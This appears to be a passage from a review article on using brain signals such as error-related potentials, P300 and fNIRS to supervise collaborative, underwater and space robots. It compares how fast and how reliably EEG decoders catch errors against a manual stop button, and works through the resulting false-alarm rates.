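None of the participants had worked with robots, and Achanccaray and colleagues point out that trained operators may respond differently. An operator who knows the machine might recognise a bad grip before the part falls, which would make her brain signal more useful. But she might also react less to a jolt she has seen many times. Buerkle and colleagues intend the method to supplement existing safety systems, not replace them.

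### When a hand-guided arm becomes unpredictable

In some manufacturing work, a person guides a robot arm by hand while the arm carries the weight of the tool. The arm's admittance is how readily it moves when pushed. If the admittance changes suddenly, the arm may resist or lurch even though the person is pushing as before.

Such changes tend to happen near positions called singularities, where the arm loses the ability to move in some direction. A simple case is an arm with two links of equal length L, joined at an elbow. If the elbow is bent by an angle q from straight, the hand is 2L cos(q/2) from the shoulder. To push the hand outwards at speed v, the elbow has to turn at a speed of:

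v / (L sin(q/2))

With half-metre links and a hand speed of 0.1 metres per second, the elbow turns at about 23 degrees per second when bent by 60 degrees and about 263 degrees per second when bent by only 5 degrees. The required speed grows without limit as the arm straightens, so the controller has to intervene, for example by slowing the arm or steering it away from the straight position. The person may not understand why the arm suddenly feels different.

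*Prediction-Error Negativity to Assess Singularity Avoidance Strategies in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) uses brain signals to compare ways of avoiding these positions. Prediction-error negativity is a dip in voltage that occurs when an outcome conflicts with what the person expected. Pilacinski, Christ and colleagues describe it in *Human in the collaborative loop* (2024) as a somewhat different class of ErrP. According to Achanccaray and colleagues, the strategy people preferred produced the weaker ErrPs and made the robot respond faster.

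The researchers analysed the recordings from 32 electrodes offline, so the robot did not act on the signal. Offline analysis is enough for choosing between two control programs, because an engineer can average many responses to each program and does not need to recognise any single one. *Prediction-Error Negativity in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, a thesis on the same signal, investigates how changes in admittance affect the signal and aims to use it to measure and improve the robot's predictability. Questionnaires can also reveal which program people prefer, but not when during a movement the arm surprised them.

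These experiments also show that the signal can still be detected during physical work. Pilacinski and colleagues describe another experiment with active participants, in which the person and the robot could run into an obstacle together. The prediction-error signal was larger when this created a conflict, and its size differed between levels of conflict. They conclude that most other work on controlling robots with brain signals has relied on people who only watched.

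In *Neuroadaptation in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, Singh, Liu and Lin (2023) had a hand-guided robot adapt to the operator's brain signals during the task. The aim is to adjust the forces between the operator and the robot to suit the operator, since the arm's admittance varies across its workspace. A misread signal would do little harm, because the arm might feel slightly too stiff for a moment and later signals could correct it. But the operator still has her hands on the arm, so this is collaboration under direct control, not supervision of an autonomous robot.

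### Workload, stress and fear beside a robot

Working beside a robot can affect a person even when nothing goes wrong. Achanccaray and colleagues note that the robot's size, speed and path influence mental workload, and that being near it can make people fear injury. Automation can also speed up work and leave people with less control over it.

Few studies have used EEG to measure these effects during production-like work. *Comparative analysis of mental workload in adaptive human robot collaboration* compares assembly without a robot, with a robot, and with a robot plus guidance throughout the task. The researchers measured workload with an EEG cap and productivity with a checklist over three 30-minute periods. Workload fell from the first arrangement to the third, and productivity rose. Only three people took part, so individual differences could easily explain the pattern. Practice could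 too, if everyone did the arrangements in the same order. The researchers used EEG to compare the arrangements, which is much easier than using it to adjust a robot's behaviour from moment to moment.

A larger experiment by John (2024) tested how workload affects the error signal by having 24 people move an industrial blasting robot while doing mental arithmetic. The extra work weakened the signal, though the researchers again analysed the EEG only afterwards.

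In *EEG-Based Empathic Safe Cobot*, Borboni, Elamvazuthi and Cusano built a collaborative robot that responds to a person's fear, as measured by EEG. Fear could reveal a dangerous movement that the robot's own sensors do not recognise as a threat. But fear also depends on the person, so a new worker may be afraid of a safe arm, while an experienced one may feel calm beside an arm that is about to hit her. The robot would then be most cautious around new workers, which may be sensible, but it could not treat the absence of fear as a sign of safety.

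Stress can also be reduced without measuring it. *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* cites earlier work in which sounds, lights and projected images made it easier to understand what a robot was about to do. A lamp that shows where the arm will go next needs no decoder or calibration. An EEG system for reducing stress should therefore have to outperform a robot with good signals, not just one with none.

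### What changes on a production line

Each station on a production line has a fixed time, called the cycle time, to finish its part of the job. The drilling experiment had no such limit. Its six filmed sessions contained 980 trials and lasted about 302 minutes, or roughly 18 seconds a trial including pauses. In a 30-second cycle, a single 8.2-second interruption would use more than a quarter of the time. With no stock of parts between stations, the next worker would have to wait too.

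The robot's speed also determines which mistakes a detection can prevent. Pilacinski and colleagues note that safety rules usually limit a robot to 250 millimetres per second where its workspace overlaps with a person's. At that speed, an arm travels 20 centimetres during a 0.8-second EEG recording. A conventional industrial robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 1.6 metres, enough to complete many mistakes before the decoder could detect them.

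The low speed limit makes collaborative robots less productive. Pilacinski and colleagues suggest that brain signals might help, because they can reveal a person's movement up to half a second before it begins. They propose combining these signals with data from cameras and wearable sensors to calculate the risk of a collision. The robot would change its path when the person's movement was slow and predictable, slow down when it was fast, and stop when the sensor data did not show what the person was doing. Earlier warning might allow the robot to work faster the rest of the time. This is still a concept, and they warn that mistaking the direction of a movement, or which limb was moving, could endanger the worker.

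Movement disturbs the EEG signal. The volunteers in the drilling experiment sat still and avoided gesturing while the decoder was recording, but a line worker walks, turns her head and lifts things. Dry electrodes would be more convenient for a factory because they take less time to put on, but movement affects them more than electrodes with conductive gel. Software can remove some of the disturbance, though this is harder when the movement coincides with the robot's mistake, as when a worker jumps back from the arm.

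Laboratory volunteers usually have one robot to watch and nothing else to react to. On a factory floor, a horn, a dropped tool, a shout or a colleague's mistake can produce a brain response that resembles an ErrP. If the worker at the next bench drops a screw, the decoder cannot determine from the EEG alone that the robot did nothing wrong. Eye tracking could show where the wearer was looking at the time. With two supervisors, the controller would also need a rule for when only one of them reacts.

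Many manufacturing faults are invisible to a supervisor, who may not notice that a screw is too loose, a hole is half a millimetre too shallow or a weld has a crack inside it. If she doesn't notice the fault, her brain produces no error signal. The experiments avoided this problem by making every mistake obvious. In the drilling task, a light showed people the right answer before the robot moved. *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* makes the related criticism that research on collaborative robots mostly covers normal operation, although real sites also have communication delays, robot failures and arms that stray from their path.

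In October 2025, Achanccaray and colleagues searched for studies that used ErrPs in human-robot collaboration and found 13, all conducted in laboratories. The search excluded papers that only developed decoders, and because it covered only ErrPs, it could have missed a factory trial that measured workload or fatigue. In 2024, Pilacinski and colleagues also found no use of brain-machine interfaces in dynamic human-robot collaboration, where both partners move. They planned to run their next tests in a research environment modelled on industrial production. Encord's warehouse recordings come from a workplace, but the people recorded were not supervising a robot.

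## What has been shown with underwater and space robots?

The supervisor of an underwater or space robot usually watches it on a screen from a ship, a control room or a spacecraft. Researchers in these fields have mostly used brain measurements to compare control interfaces, by recording people's brain activity while they use each one. They have also used them to monitor the operator's state, for example by checking whether an astronaut has taken in a warning.

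None of the studies below used a brain signal to correct a robot's mistake while the robot was working. Deep-sea inspection is only a stated goal of Oklahoma State University's project.

### What a delayed link does to a fast signal

A cable carries video and commands between a tethered underwater vehicle and its ship with little delay. A vehicle without a cable usually has to communicate by sound, because water absorbs radio waves within a short distance. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes 2 seconds to cover 3 kilometres, and the reply takes another 2. Radio signals take about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Relays and data processing add to these delays.

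The supervisor sees a mistake after half of the round-trip signal delay, and her correction takes the other half to reach the robot. A brain signal can shorten only the time between seeing the mistake and sending the correction. Suppose a decoder detects an error 0.8 seconds after the mistake appears on the screen, about as long as Baxter's decoder took, and the supervisor needs 1.1 seconds to press a stop button. The brain signal would then be 0.3 seconds faster. The table shows which signals would arrive in time, depending on how long the mistake takes to cause damage.

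| Link | Round trip | Neither signal arrives in time | Only the brain signal does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tethered vehicle | Close to 0 | Under 0.8 s | 0.8–1.1 s | Over 1.1 s |
| Robot on the Moon | 2.6 s | Under 3.4 s | 3.4–3.7 s | Over 3.7 s |
| Vehicle 3 km away, by sound | 4 s | Under 4.8 s | 4.8–5.1 s | Over 5.1 s |

The lead is 0.3 seconds on every link. For a tethered vehicle drifting towards a pipe at half a metre per second, it could prevent a collision, because the vehicle would travel 40 centimetres instead of 55 before the stop signal arrived. Over the 3-kilometre acoustic link, a vehicle at that speed would travel 2.4 metres instead of 2.55, so in a narrow passage it would hit something in either case.

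Only an onboard safeguard can prevent such a collision, for example a sonar that halts the vehicle when an obstacle comes too close. But this works only for hazards the vehicle's sensors detect. For other hazards, the vehicle has to move slowly enough for a person to intervene. At 0.1 metres per second, it would travel 48 centimetres before the brain signal reached it.

Other mistakes take much longer to do harm. If a lunar rover sets off on a ten-minute drive to the wrong rock, the supervisor can stop it by any method, and 0.3 seconds makes no practical difference.

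The robot could also announce each action and wait for an objection. Over the 3-kilometre link, it would have to wait at least 4.8 seconds with a decoder or 5.1 seconds with a button. Either wait would be acceptable before cutting a cable, but not before every small steering movement.

The delay also complicates decoding. A time-locked decoder has to start its EEG window when the movement appears on the supervisor's screen, not when the robot moves, so the console must record when it displays each image. The correction must also identify the movement it refers to, because the robot may have begun another one by the time the message arrives. With accurate time stamps, an error-related potential that arrives too late to prevent damage could still help train the robot by penalizing the past action.

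Acoustic links also carry far less data than a cable. If the supervisor receives only occasional images or position reports, she may not see the mistake at all.

### Comparing views of a flooded plant

Delay was one of the main variables in an experiment by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation*. Thirty people steered a simulated BlueROV2, a small remotely operated vehicle (ROV), through a flooded industrial plant full of pipes. They controlled it directly and did not supervise an autonomous robot. The researchers used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) to help compare three interfaces:

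- The ordinary view from the vehicle's camera.
- The same view with a vibrating suit that warned the wearer of nearby obstacles.
- An outside view, as if from a second camera about 1.7 metres from the vehicle. Software built a three-dimensional model of the surroundings from the onboard camera's images and moved the virtual camera to keep pipes from blocking the view.

Each participant used every interface with delays of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second, which made 12 conditions. If these are round-trip delays, the longest corresponds to an acoustic link of 750 metres.

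With a delay of 0.2 seconds or less, the suit helped people stay closer to the middle of the passage, but the interfaces did not differ significantly in completion time. The table shows averages for the two longer delays.

| Delay | Interface | Completion time | Share of time touching an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Ordinary view | 107.8 s | 0.091% |
| 0.5 s | Vibrating suit | 105.1 s | 0.044% |
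| 0.5 s | Outside view | 106.2 s | 0.028% |
| 1 s | Ordinary view | 118.5 s | 0.123% |
| 1 s | Vibrating suit | 118.8 s | 0.116% |
| 1 s | Outside view | 109.5 s | 0.052% |

With a one-second delay, people finished faster and spent less time touching obstacles with the outside view than with either alternative. These differences were statistically significant, but the contact times were tiny, at about 0.15 seconds per run with the ordinary view and 0.06 seconds with the outside view. Even a brief touch could damage a vehicle or a pipe, but the share of time in contact doesn't measure the number or force of collisions.

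The fNIRS results are harder to interpret. The interfaces differed significantly only at a delay of 0.5 seconds, when activity in two areas at the front of the brain was lower with the ordinary view than with the outside view. Xu and colleagues interpret the lower activity as "cognitive disengagement", meaning that the task overwhelmed people's working memory and they stopped putting in mental effort.

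However, the researchers had predicted before the experiment that the outside view would prevent a sharp rise in workload. Brain activity was higher with that view, but they still count the result as support for their prediction. If low activity can mean either that the task is easy or that the person has given up, fNIRS alone cannot show which interface is better.

The performance results only weakly support the idea that people disengaged. With a 0.5-second delay, people touched obstacles more with the ordinary view than with the outside view, but they took less than two seconds longer. With a one-second delay, when they performed worst, the difference in brain activity disappeared. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a long delay overwhelms people whatever the interface, but the outside view still helped them. In one of the two brain areas, the overall comparison of the three interfaces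 was also not significant (p = 0.089), which weakens the evidence for differences between individual pairs. The outside view may instead have taken more effort to interpret but helped people enough to justify that effort.

The delay in the fNIRS signal was not a problem here because each run lasted at least 90 seconds and the researchers needed only one estimate per run.

Offshore companies use much larger "work-class" ROVs for underwater repair and construction. *Evaluating the WROV Pilot Interface to Improve User Experience*, a 2025 WorkBoat Show conference session, presented an evaluation of pilots' interfaces in simulated operations using EEG, heart activity, eye tracking and NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. A leading offshore technology company collaborated on some of the studies. According to the session's description, preliminary findings indicate that redesigned interfaces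 can reduce workload and improve performance. The description doesn't include the number of pilots or any measurements, so it is evidence of commercial interest but not of how well the method works.

### Pilots in a crewed submersible

The crew of a submersible ride inside it, so they have no communication delay, but they have to concentrate for long periods. Pilots of Jiaolong, a Chinese submersible that can dive below 7,000 metres, usually spend 8 to 10 hours piloting in the dark during a deep dive.

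Yang, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *EEG and ECG changes during deep-sea manned submersible operation*, recorded heart activity and EEG in six experienced Jiaolong pilots before, during and after a three-hour exercise in a test pool. Working in pairs, the pilots dived, touched the bottom, cruised, collected soil with the submersible's robot hands and surfaced. The researchers used a single EEG electrode at the crown of the head and recorded for four minutes at a time before the exercise, 1.5 and 2.5 hours into it, and once it was over.

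The pilots' heart rate rose during the exercise, and their average stress rating rose from 0.5 to 1.4 on a scale of 0 to 10. After 2.5 hours, theta waves made up a larger share of the EEG than before the exercise.

It is unclear whether alpha waves rose or fell. The paper's abstract and discussion report a fall, which would suggest that the pilots were working harder, but its results section reports a rise, which would suggest that they were getting tired.

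Yang and colleagues also measured the ratio of the pilots' alpha power with eyes closed to that with eyes open, which normally falls as people become sleepy. The ratio was lower after 2.5 hours and stayed low after the exercise, which the researchers interpret as a sign of declining alertness. The pilots reported almost no exhaustion, with an average rating below 1 out of 10. If the ratio did reflect declining alertness, it could warn of fatigue before a pilot feels it, but the study did not test whether the pilots' performance had declined.

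The type of work may also explain these changes. The pilots were cruising at the 1.5-hour measurement and using the robot hands at the 2.5-hour one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of the task. With only six people, one unusual pilot could shift the average considerably.

The method would need changes for live monitoring. To measure the ratio, each pilot had to close his eyes repeatedly for 30 seconds at a time, which was safe only because the other pilot was working. A lone ROV pilot could not do this while the vehicle was moving.

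### Finding mines in sonar images

An underwater survey can produce more sonar images than people can examine closely. In *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, Barngrover et al. used brain responses to help sort these images. The participants judged images and did not supervise a robot.

A computer program first picked out small areas that might contain a mine-like object. The researchers showed these areas to participants in rapid succession, and an EEG decoder gave each one an "interest score" based on the person's brain response. Rare targets produce a stronger response, so the researchers kept targets at 4% of the images by adding images known to contain none. On a real mission, operators wouldn't know the share of targets in advance, so they would have to estimate how many empty images to add.

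Barngrover et al. tested the system with six people. With some of them, it found mine-like objects more accurately than the computer program alone, but with others it did worse. They then trained another classifier that combined 34 features of each image with the EEG scores. They divided 450 sonar images equally between training and testing, and the test half contained about 75 mine-like objects. The combined classifier did better than both the program alone and the program followed by the best single viewer.

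However, the combined classifier used scores from five or six people for every image, so some of the improvement may have come from having more viewers. A fairer test would compare the classifier with a simple average of the same people's scores, or with the buttons they would have pressed. Having five people view every image would also take far more staff time.

A robot's controller could combine EEG with its own sensor data in the same way. But it would usually have only one supervisor, and the single-viewer results show that performance depends heavily on the individual.

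### The European Space Agency's early studies

The European Space Agency (ESA) was investigating brain-machine interfaces in the mid-2000s. Its call for a study requested a literature survey and an estimate of when non-invasive interfaces might become practical, not an experiment. Several European research teams contributed. Ferrez and Millán, who ran some of the first experiments with errors made by brain interfaces, wrote one of the reports with Anna Buttfield.

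In *Prospects of Brain-Machine Interfaces for Space System Control*, a 2006 conference paper from the same programme, Menon, de Negueruela and colleagues suggest that a brain interface could help astronauts control robots outside the spacecraft, which would reduce the need for dangerous spacewalks. It could also help when a stiff spacesuit limits their movements. Menon and colleagues expected such commands to be accurate, with minimal delay.

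Their own figures did not yet support this. Most EEG interfaces at the time transmitted less than 0.5 bits per second. A choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, so an astronaut using one of these interfaces would have needed more than two seconds to make that choice. Interfaces that did not have to wait for a cue could respond in under a second, but they were less accurate.

Menon and colleagues also say that equipment for use in space must be light, comfortable and easy to use in microgravity. It must not interfere with the spacecraft's electronics, and it must be highly reliable because the crew cannot repair it. They rule out large brain scanners and favour EEG. They recommend keeping existing controls and adding brain interfaces to them, starting with non-critical secondary computers. They also propose combining brain signals with muscle signals from the arms, which DelPreto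 and colleagues later tested with Baxter.

A later assessment, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Space Applications* (2011), was still optimistic. It concludes that the technology has "considerable potential" on board spacecraft and suggests that mental commands could avoid the delays of manual control in microgravity, although decoding them would still take time. The best case would be an astronaut inside a space station operating a robotic arm outside, because the link between them adds almost no delay.

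### Checking that an operator has processed an alert

Kirchner, Woehrle and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) took a more cautious approach. In *Towards Operator Monitoring via Brain Reading*, they argue that direct brain control is risky in space. They propose checking for a P300 after each alert, as in the exoskeleton set-up described earlier, to decide whether to give the astronaut more time to respond or repeat the alert more prominently.

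The researchers tested the decoder on three men playing a simulated labyrinth game, in which the player tilts a board to guide a ball. Symbols appeared about once a second. The players had to press a buzzer for the rare important ones and ignore the others, which looked very similar. The researchers recorded five sessions with 62 electrodes.

The players missed too few important symbols to train the decoder on examples of misses, so the researchers used responses to unimportant symbols instead. They assumed that the brain reacts similarly to a symbol it ignores and one it fails to process. This is plausible but not certain, since a person might notice an alert and misunderstand it. Only the important symbols required a button press, so brain activity from preparing to press it may also have helped the decoder.

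With its filters, the decoder achieved an average F-measure of 0.72 to 0.74. The F-measure combines sensitivity with precision (the share of detections that are correct), and a perfect decoder scores 1. If the sensitivity was about 73%, the system would repeat roughly a quarter of the alerts that the operator had already processed.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest training the decoder to treat failing to repeat a missed alert as a more serious mistake than repeating an alert unnecessarily. As a backup, they also propose that the system issue a more urgent alert if the operator has not responded after ten seconds, even when the decoder has detected a P300, so that the decoder can delay a repetition but not prevent it.

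Training data is particularly hard to collect for space missions, because recording astronauts in microgravity before a mission is expensive and often impossible. The researchers suggest recording them on Earth in a simulator. A decoder trained on one part of a session worked about as well on another part, but performance fell significantly on a different day and with a different person. They therefore recommend a short calibration at the start of each session, using earlier recordings to shorten it. Collecting 420 examples in the labyrinth task took about eight minutes.

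In one session, they also removed electrodes one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least. Performance did not fall significantly until only 17 were left. But they chose these electrodes after seeing the data from all 62, so the same 17 might not work as well on another day or for another astronaut.

### Pacing work with several robots

In a later experiment, the DFKI group used the P300 to control how quickly tasks arrived. Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *An Intelligent Man-Machine Interface*, had six men supervise several simulated robots. The men received instructions to have a robot send a message, drive to a landmark or return to its lander to recharge. The robots drove along routes the men set, so this was closer to supervisory control than the ROV experiment was.

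Each message appeared for 1.1 seconds. The researchers expected a smaller P300 if the operator was still busy with an earlier task, so the interface adjusted the interval between messages based on whether it detected a P300. The interval started at 25 seconds and could range from 5 to 35 seconds. The interface shortened it by 5 seconds after two detections in a row and lengthened it by 5 seconds after two failures in a row.

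Every participant completed six runs of 30 tasks. The interval averaged 25 seconds in the first two runs and 15 seconds in the next two. In the last two, the adaptive runs, the decoder controlled the interval. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) in live use was 0.77 in the first adaptive run and 0.78 in the second, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The adaptive runs were about 29% shorter than those with 25-second intervals, but not significantly different in length from those with 15-second intervals. Workload ratings did not differ significantly among the three arrangements either. A fixed 15-second interval would therefore have saved as much time without EEG. The adaptive runs also came last, so practice may have helped.

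Adaptation could still be useful if different operators need different intervals. The results from the first adaptive run show how much they varied.

| Participant | Balanced accuracy | Average interval | Late or missed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 12.7 s | 4 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 9.9 s | 0 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 16.3 s | 4 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 19.2 s | 5 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 19.6 s | 1 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 10.5 s | 1 |

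Participant 4 had one of the longest intervals and the most late or missed responses. His computer use also differed from the other participants', and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the interface adapted to his abilities.

His decoder was also the least accurate, which could have lengthened the interval by itself. Suppose an operator produces a P300 after every message. A decoder that detects 77% of them will detect both of two consecutive P300s 59% of the time and miss both 5% of the time. If it detects only 65%, the figures are 42% and 12%. The interface would then give the operator with the less accurate decoder less work, even if he was just as attentive. Decoder accuracy does not explain every long interval, since participant 5 had one despite a fairly accurate decoder.

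The averaged recordings are better evidence that the P300 reflected the demands of the work. During the adaptive runs, it was smaller after short intervals than after long ones. The researchers attribute this to the operators still being busy with earlier tasks. They cite evidence that the interval itself affects the P300 only when it is under about 6 to 8 seconds. But some intervals in the adaptive runs were 5 seconds, so the interval itself may account for part of the difference.

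Of these studies, this one comes closest to brain-based supervision because its system worked in a closed loop with several robots. But the decoder changed only the timing of messages. If a robot drove to the wrong landmark, a P300 after the last message could show that the operator had probably taken in the instruction, but not that he had noticed the robot's mistake.

### A brain interface on the International Space Station

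Two astronauts have since used a brain interface in orbit. Science in Poland's *Polish brain-computer interface confirmed 'to work in space'* describes PhotonGrav, an experiment on the International Space Station during the Ax-4 mission. The Polish company Cortivision supplied an fNIRS headset. Each astronaut completed three sessions of about 30 minutes. They first provided calibration data, then moved a bar on a screen by concentrating or relaxing.

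The system recognised the intended state with an average accuracy of 82%, above the researchers' target of 70%. Guessing would be right half the time if the two states were equally common. The figures come from Cortivision, and the article does not give the number of attempts or each astronaut's score. Because the astronauts changed their mental state on purpose, the result does not show that the headset could detect overload in someone busy with a robot.

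PhotonGrav did show that caps that fitted perfectly on Earth became too tight in microgravity, where body fluids shift towards the head. The team had to provide several sizes, and EEG caps would probably need the same. The fNIRS signals were also stronger than comparable ones recorded on Earth, so a decoder trained before launch might need adjusting in orbit. PhotonGrav did not test this because its system learned each astronaut's patterns afresh in every session. The researchers next plan to study people on Earth who lie with their legs raised, which produces a similar shift of fluids.

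## Is a brain signal faster and more reliable than a stop button?

On present evidence, a brain signal is neither faster nor more reliable than a stop button if the supervisor already has a hand on the button. In the closest available comparison, people squeezed a ball whenever a motorised arm brace moved the wrong way. They took about 0.72 seconds and missed 2% of the errors, while an EEG decoder took about 0.77 seconds and missed 40%. The comparison favours the hand because people held the ball throughout and had no other task. A worker with both hands on a part would need longer to reach a button, so an EEG signal could still get to the robot first.

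### The brain's head start

In Oklahoma State University's announcement, Hemanth Manjunatha claims that the brain reacts to an error faster than a person can move a hand to fix it. He is right that the brain reacts quickly. When Baxter chose the wrong target, the error-related potential (ErrP) became visible as early as 200 milliseconds after the arm moved and reached its negative peak at about 250 milliseconds.

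However, the robot can respond only after a decoder has recorded the ErrP and recognised it. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues' system recorded for 800 milliseconds and then calculated for another 10 to 30 milliseconds, although they suggest that supervisors could tell a robot to stop "instantaneously" without pushing a button.

*EEG & EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (Kueper, Chari and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful measurement of how quickly the hand responds. Eight students wore a motorised brace that bent and straightened the right elbow. In six of every 30 movements, the brace reversed direction for a quarter of a second, and the students squeezed an air-filled ball in the left hand as soon as they felt the reversal. The median response time was 0.72 seconds, and individual medians ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 seconds.

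The table compares these times for an abrupt error by an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second. The assumptions are that the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 seconds and that decoding takes 0.02 seconds with either window.

| Stage | EEG, 800 ms window | EEG, 250 ms window | Ball squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, or noticing and squeezing | 0.80 s | 0.25 s | 0.72 s |
| Decoding | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | None |
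| Braking | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| **Total** | **1.02 s** | **0.47 s** | **0.92 s** |
| Distance travelled | 23.0 cm | 9.3 cm | 20.5 cm |

The brain's response occurs during the recording, so it adds no further delay. With the 800-millisecond window, waiting for the recording to finish cancels the brain signal's entire lead over a physical reaction. The decoder would still be faster than the three slowest of Kueper and colleagues' eight participants, whose median reaction times were at least 0.83 seconds.

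If the 250-millisecond window from the UR10 emergency study opens with the error, it closes before the main peaks of the brain signal arrive, so a stop would take longer than the window's length suggests. If the window ended 450 milliseconds after the error, the arm would stop after 0.67 seconds, still a quarter of a second sooner than with the ball squeeze. But the UR10 decoder was never used to stop a robot live, so nobody knows how many errors it would catch or how many false stops it would cause.

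These totals also leave out the time a fault takes to become apparent. In the tool-naming experiment from *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*, about five seconds passed between the start of the arm's movement and the pointing gesture that showed whether the robot was wrong. This delay matters far more than a tenth of a second of decoding. It could favour either method. A person may hesitate to press a button on a suspicion, but a suspicion that grows slowly may not produce a clear ErrP.

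The 0.72 seconds is close to a best case for a hand response. The students had practised, expected an error every few movements and did not have to reach for anything or choose between responses. They also felt the errors, whereas a supervisor would usually have to see them. The earlier example of remote vehicles allowed 1.1 seconds for pressing a button, which made the brain signal 0.3 seconds faster. If the supervisor pressed as quickly as the students squeezed, the button would be faster by just under 0.1 seconds.

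### The same errors, reported by hand and by EEG

*IntEr-HRI Competition*, by Chari, Kueper and colleagues, describes a 2023 competition at an artificial intelligence conference that used the brace recordings. Six teams registered and three reached the live stage, where their decoders received EEG over the internet from one of the original participants, more than three months after the training recordings. Two of the three teams, including the one with the best offline results, detected no errors.

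*Advancing passive BCIs* (2024) describes the winning decoder. It analysed the latest 800 milliseconds of EEG. Its score typically passed the threshold about 750 milliseconds after an error, and the calculation added about 20 milliseconds. The team chose a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, knowing that the decoder would miss more errors.

| | Ball squeeze | Winning EEG decoder, live |
|---|---|---|
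| People tested | 8 | 1 |
| Errors reported | 471 of 480 (98%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False reports | 5 in about 1,920 error-free movements | 2 in 120 movements |
| Typical time after the error | 0.72 s | About 0.77 s |

The decoder's balanced accuracy had been 95.7% on stored recordings of the same person, but it was 79% live. Its live results also varied within the session. The participant completed two sets of movements while squeezing the ball and two without responding. In each pair, the decoder caught two of five errors in the first set and four of five in the second. It therefore caught six of ten errors both with and without squeezing, which suggests that it did not rely on brain activity from preparing to squeeze. But with only ten errors in each condition, only a large difference would have been detectable.

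The competition organisers also gave the decoder high scores for speed, between 0.78 and 0.91 out of 1, but these scores are weak evidence of how soon a robot could have stopped. The team subtracted 800 milliseconds from each detection time to estimate when the error had begun, and the organisers scored that estimate together with the calculation time. A decoder could therefore score well even if it detected an error only after the error had ended, provided it estimated the start time correctly.

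The hand figures come from eight people and the live EEG figures from one, on a different day, so this was not a head-to-head trial. Chari and colleagues do not report how quickly or reliably that person squeezed the ball during the live sets, which would have given a direct comparison. Achanccaray and colleagues describe no comparison with a manual stop in their review, and no such trial appears to exist. It would be simple to run, since a person can wear an EEG cap and hold a button at the same time.

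Using both methods would add little in conditions like these. If the robot stopped whenever the student squeezed the ball or the decoder detected an error, and the two methods failed independently, the share of errors reported would rise from 98.1% to 99.3%, but false reports would become about seven times as common. The gain might be smaller because an error that the person doesn't notice produces neither a squeeze nor an ErrP. But the students may have felt some of the nine unreported errors and forgotten to squeeze, and a decoder might catch those.

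### Thirteen laboratory studies

The brace moved the person wearing it, so it differs from a robot under supervision. The 2026 review by Achanccaray and colleagues covers human-robot collaboration more broadly, with 13 laboratory studies spanning nine years. Researchers decoded ErrPs live in eight of the studies and analysed the recordings afterwards in the other five. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% in the drilling experiment with Baxter to 87.2% in an experiment where a robot learned the meaning of gestures.

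In seven of the studies, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes, usually in 20 to 35% of trials. In the other six, unexpected actions arose while the robot was learning or interacting with its surroundings. Programming the mistakes lets researchers collect enough examples in an hour, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to apply elsewhere. With 20 to 35% of actions wrong, a decoder that never reported an error would be right 65 to 80% of the time, which is better than some of the accuracies in the review's range.

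The review gives only each study's accuracy, not its sensitivity and specificity, so a factory could not use it to predict how often its robot would stop. The range also omits the best result. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), one of the 13 studies, reports a balanced accuracy of 90% for live detection with a real robot. With so few trials, guessing would have scored around 60%. Individual scores ran from 73% to 98%, so the detector would be useful for some supervisors and poor for others.

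### Why a better robot makes the alarm less informative

An alarm is more likely to be real if the robot often makes mistakes. If e is the share of the robot's actions that are wrong, the share of alarms that follow a real error is:

(e × sensitivity) / (e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose a decoder has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If 30% of the robot's actions are wrong, as in many experiments, 63% of the decoder's alarms are real. If 1% of the actions are wrong, only about 4% of the alarms are real. The table applies this to an eight-hour shift in which the robot acts once every ten seconds, making 2,880 actions.

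| Actions that are wrong | Errors detected | Errors missed | False stops | Stops that follow a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 691 | 173 | 403 | 63% |
| 10% | 230 | 58 | 518 | 31% |
| 1% | 23 | 6 | 570 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 575 | 0.4% |

With 1% of actions wrong, the robot would stop for no reason about every 50 seconds. If each false stop lasted eight seconds, roughly the delay after a decoder stop and a gesture in the drilling experiment, the line would lose 76 minutes of the shift.

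This decoder is triggered by 80% of errors and 20% of correct actions, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an error by four. If 30% of actions are wrong, an alarm raises the odds from 3:7 to 12:7. If only 1% are wrong, it raises them from 1:99 to 4:99. For half of the alarms to be real at that 1% error rate, an error would have to be 99 times as likely as a correct action to trigger the decoder, which at 80% sensitivity requires a specificity of about 99.2%.

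A stricter threshold raises specificity but lowers sensitivity. The next table gives rounded counts for a hypothetical case in which 1% of actions are wrong and the decoder's scores for errors and for correct actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Errors detected | Errors missed | False stops | Stops that follow a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 23 | 6 | 570 | 4% |
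| 90% | 66% | 19 | 10 | 285 | 6% |
| 95% | 52% | 15 | 14 | 143 | 9% |
| 99% | 26% | 7 | 21 | 29 | 21% |
| 99.9% | 8% | 2 | 27 | 3 | 45% |

No row would suit an emergency stop. Getting false stops below 30 a shift would mean missing about three-quarters of the errors, and most of the remaining stops would still be false.

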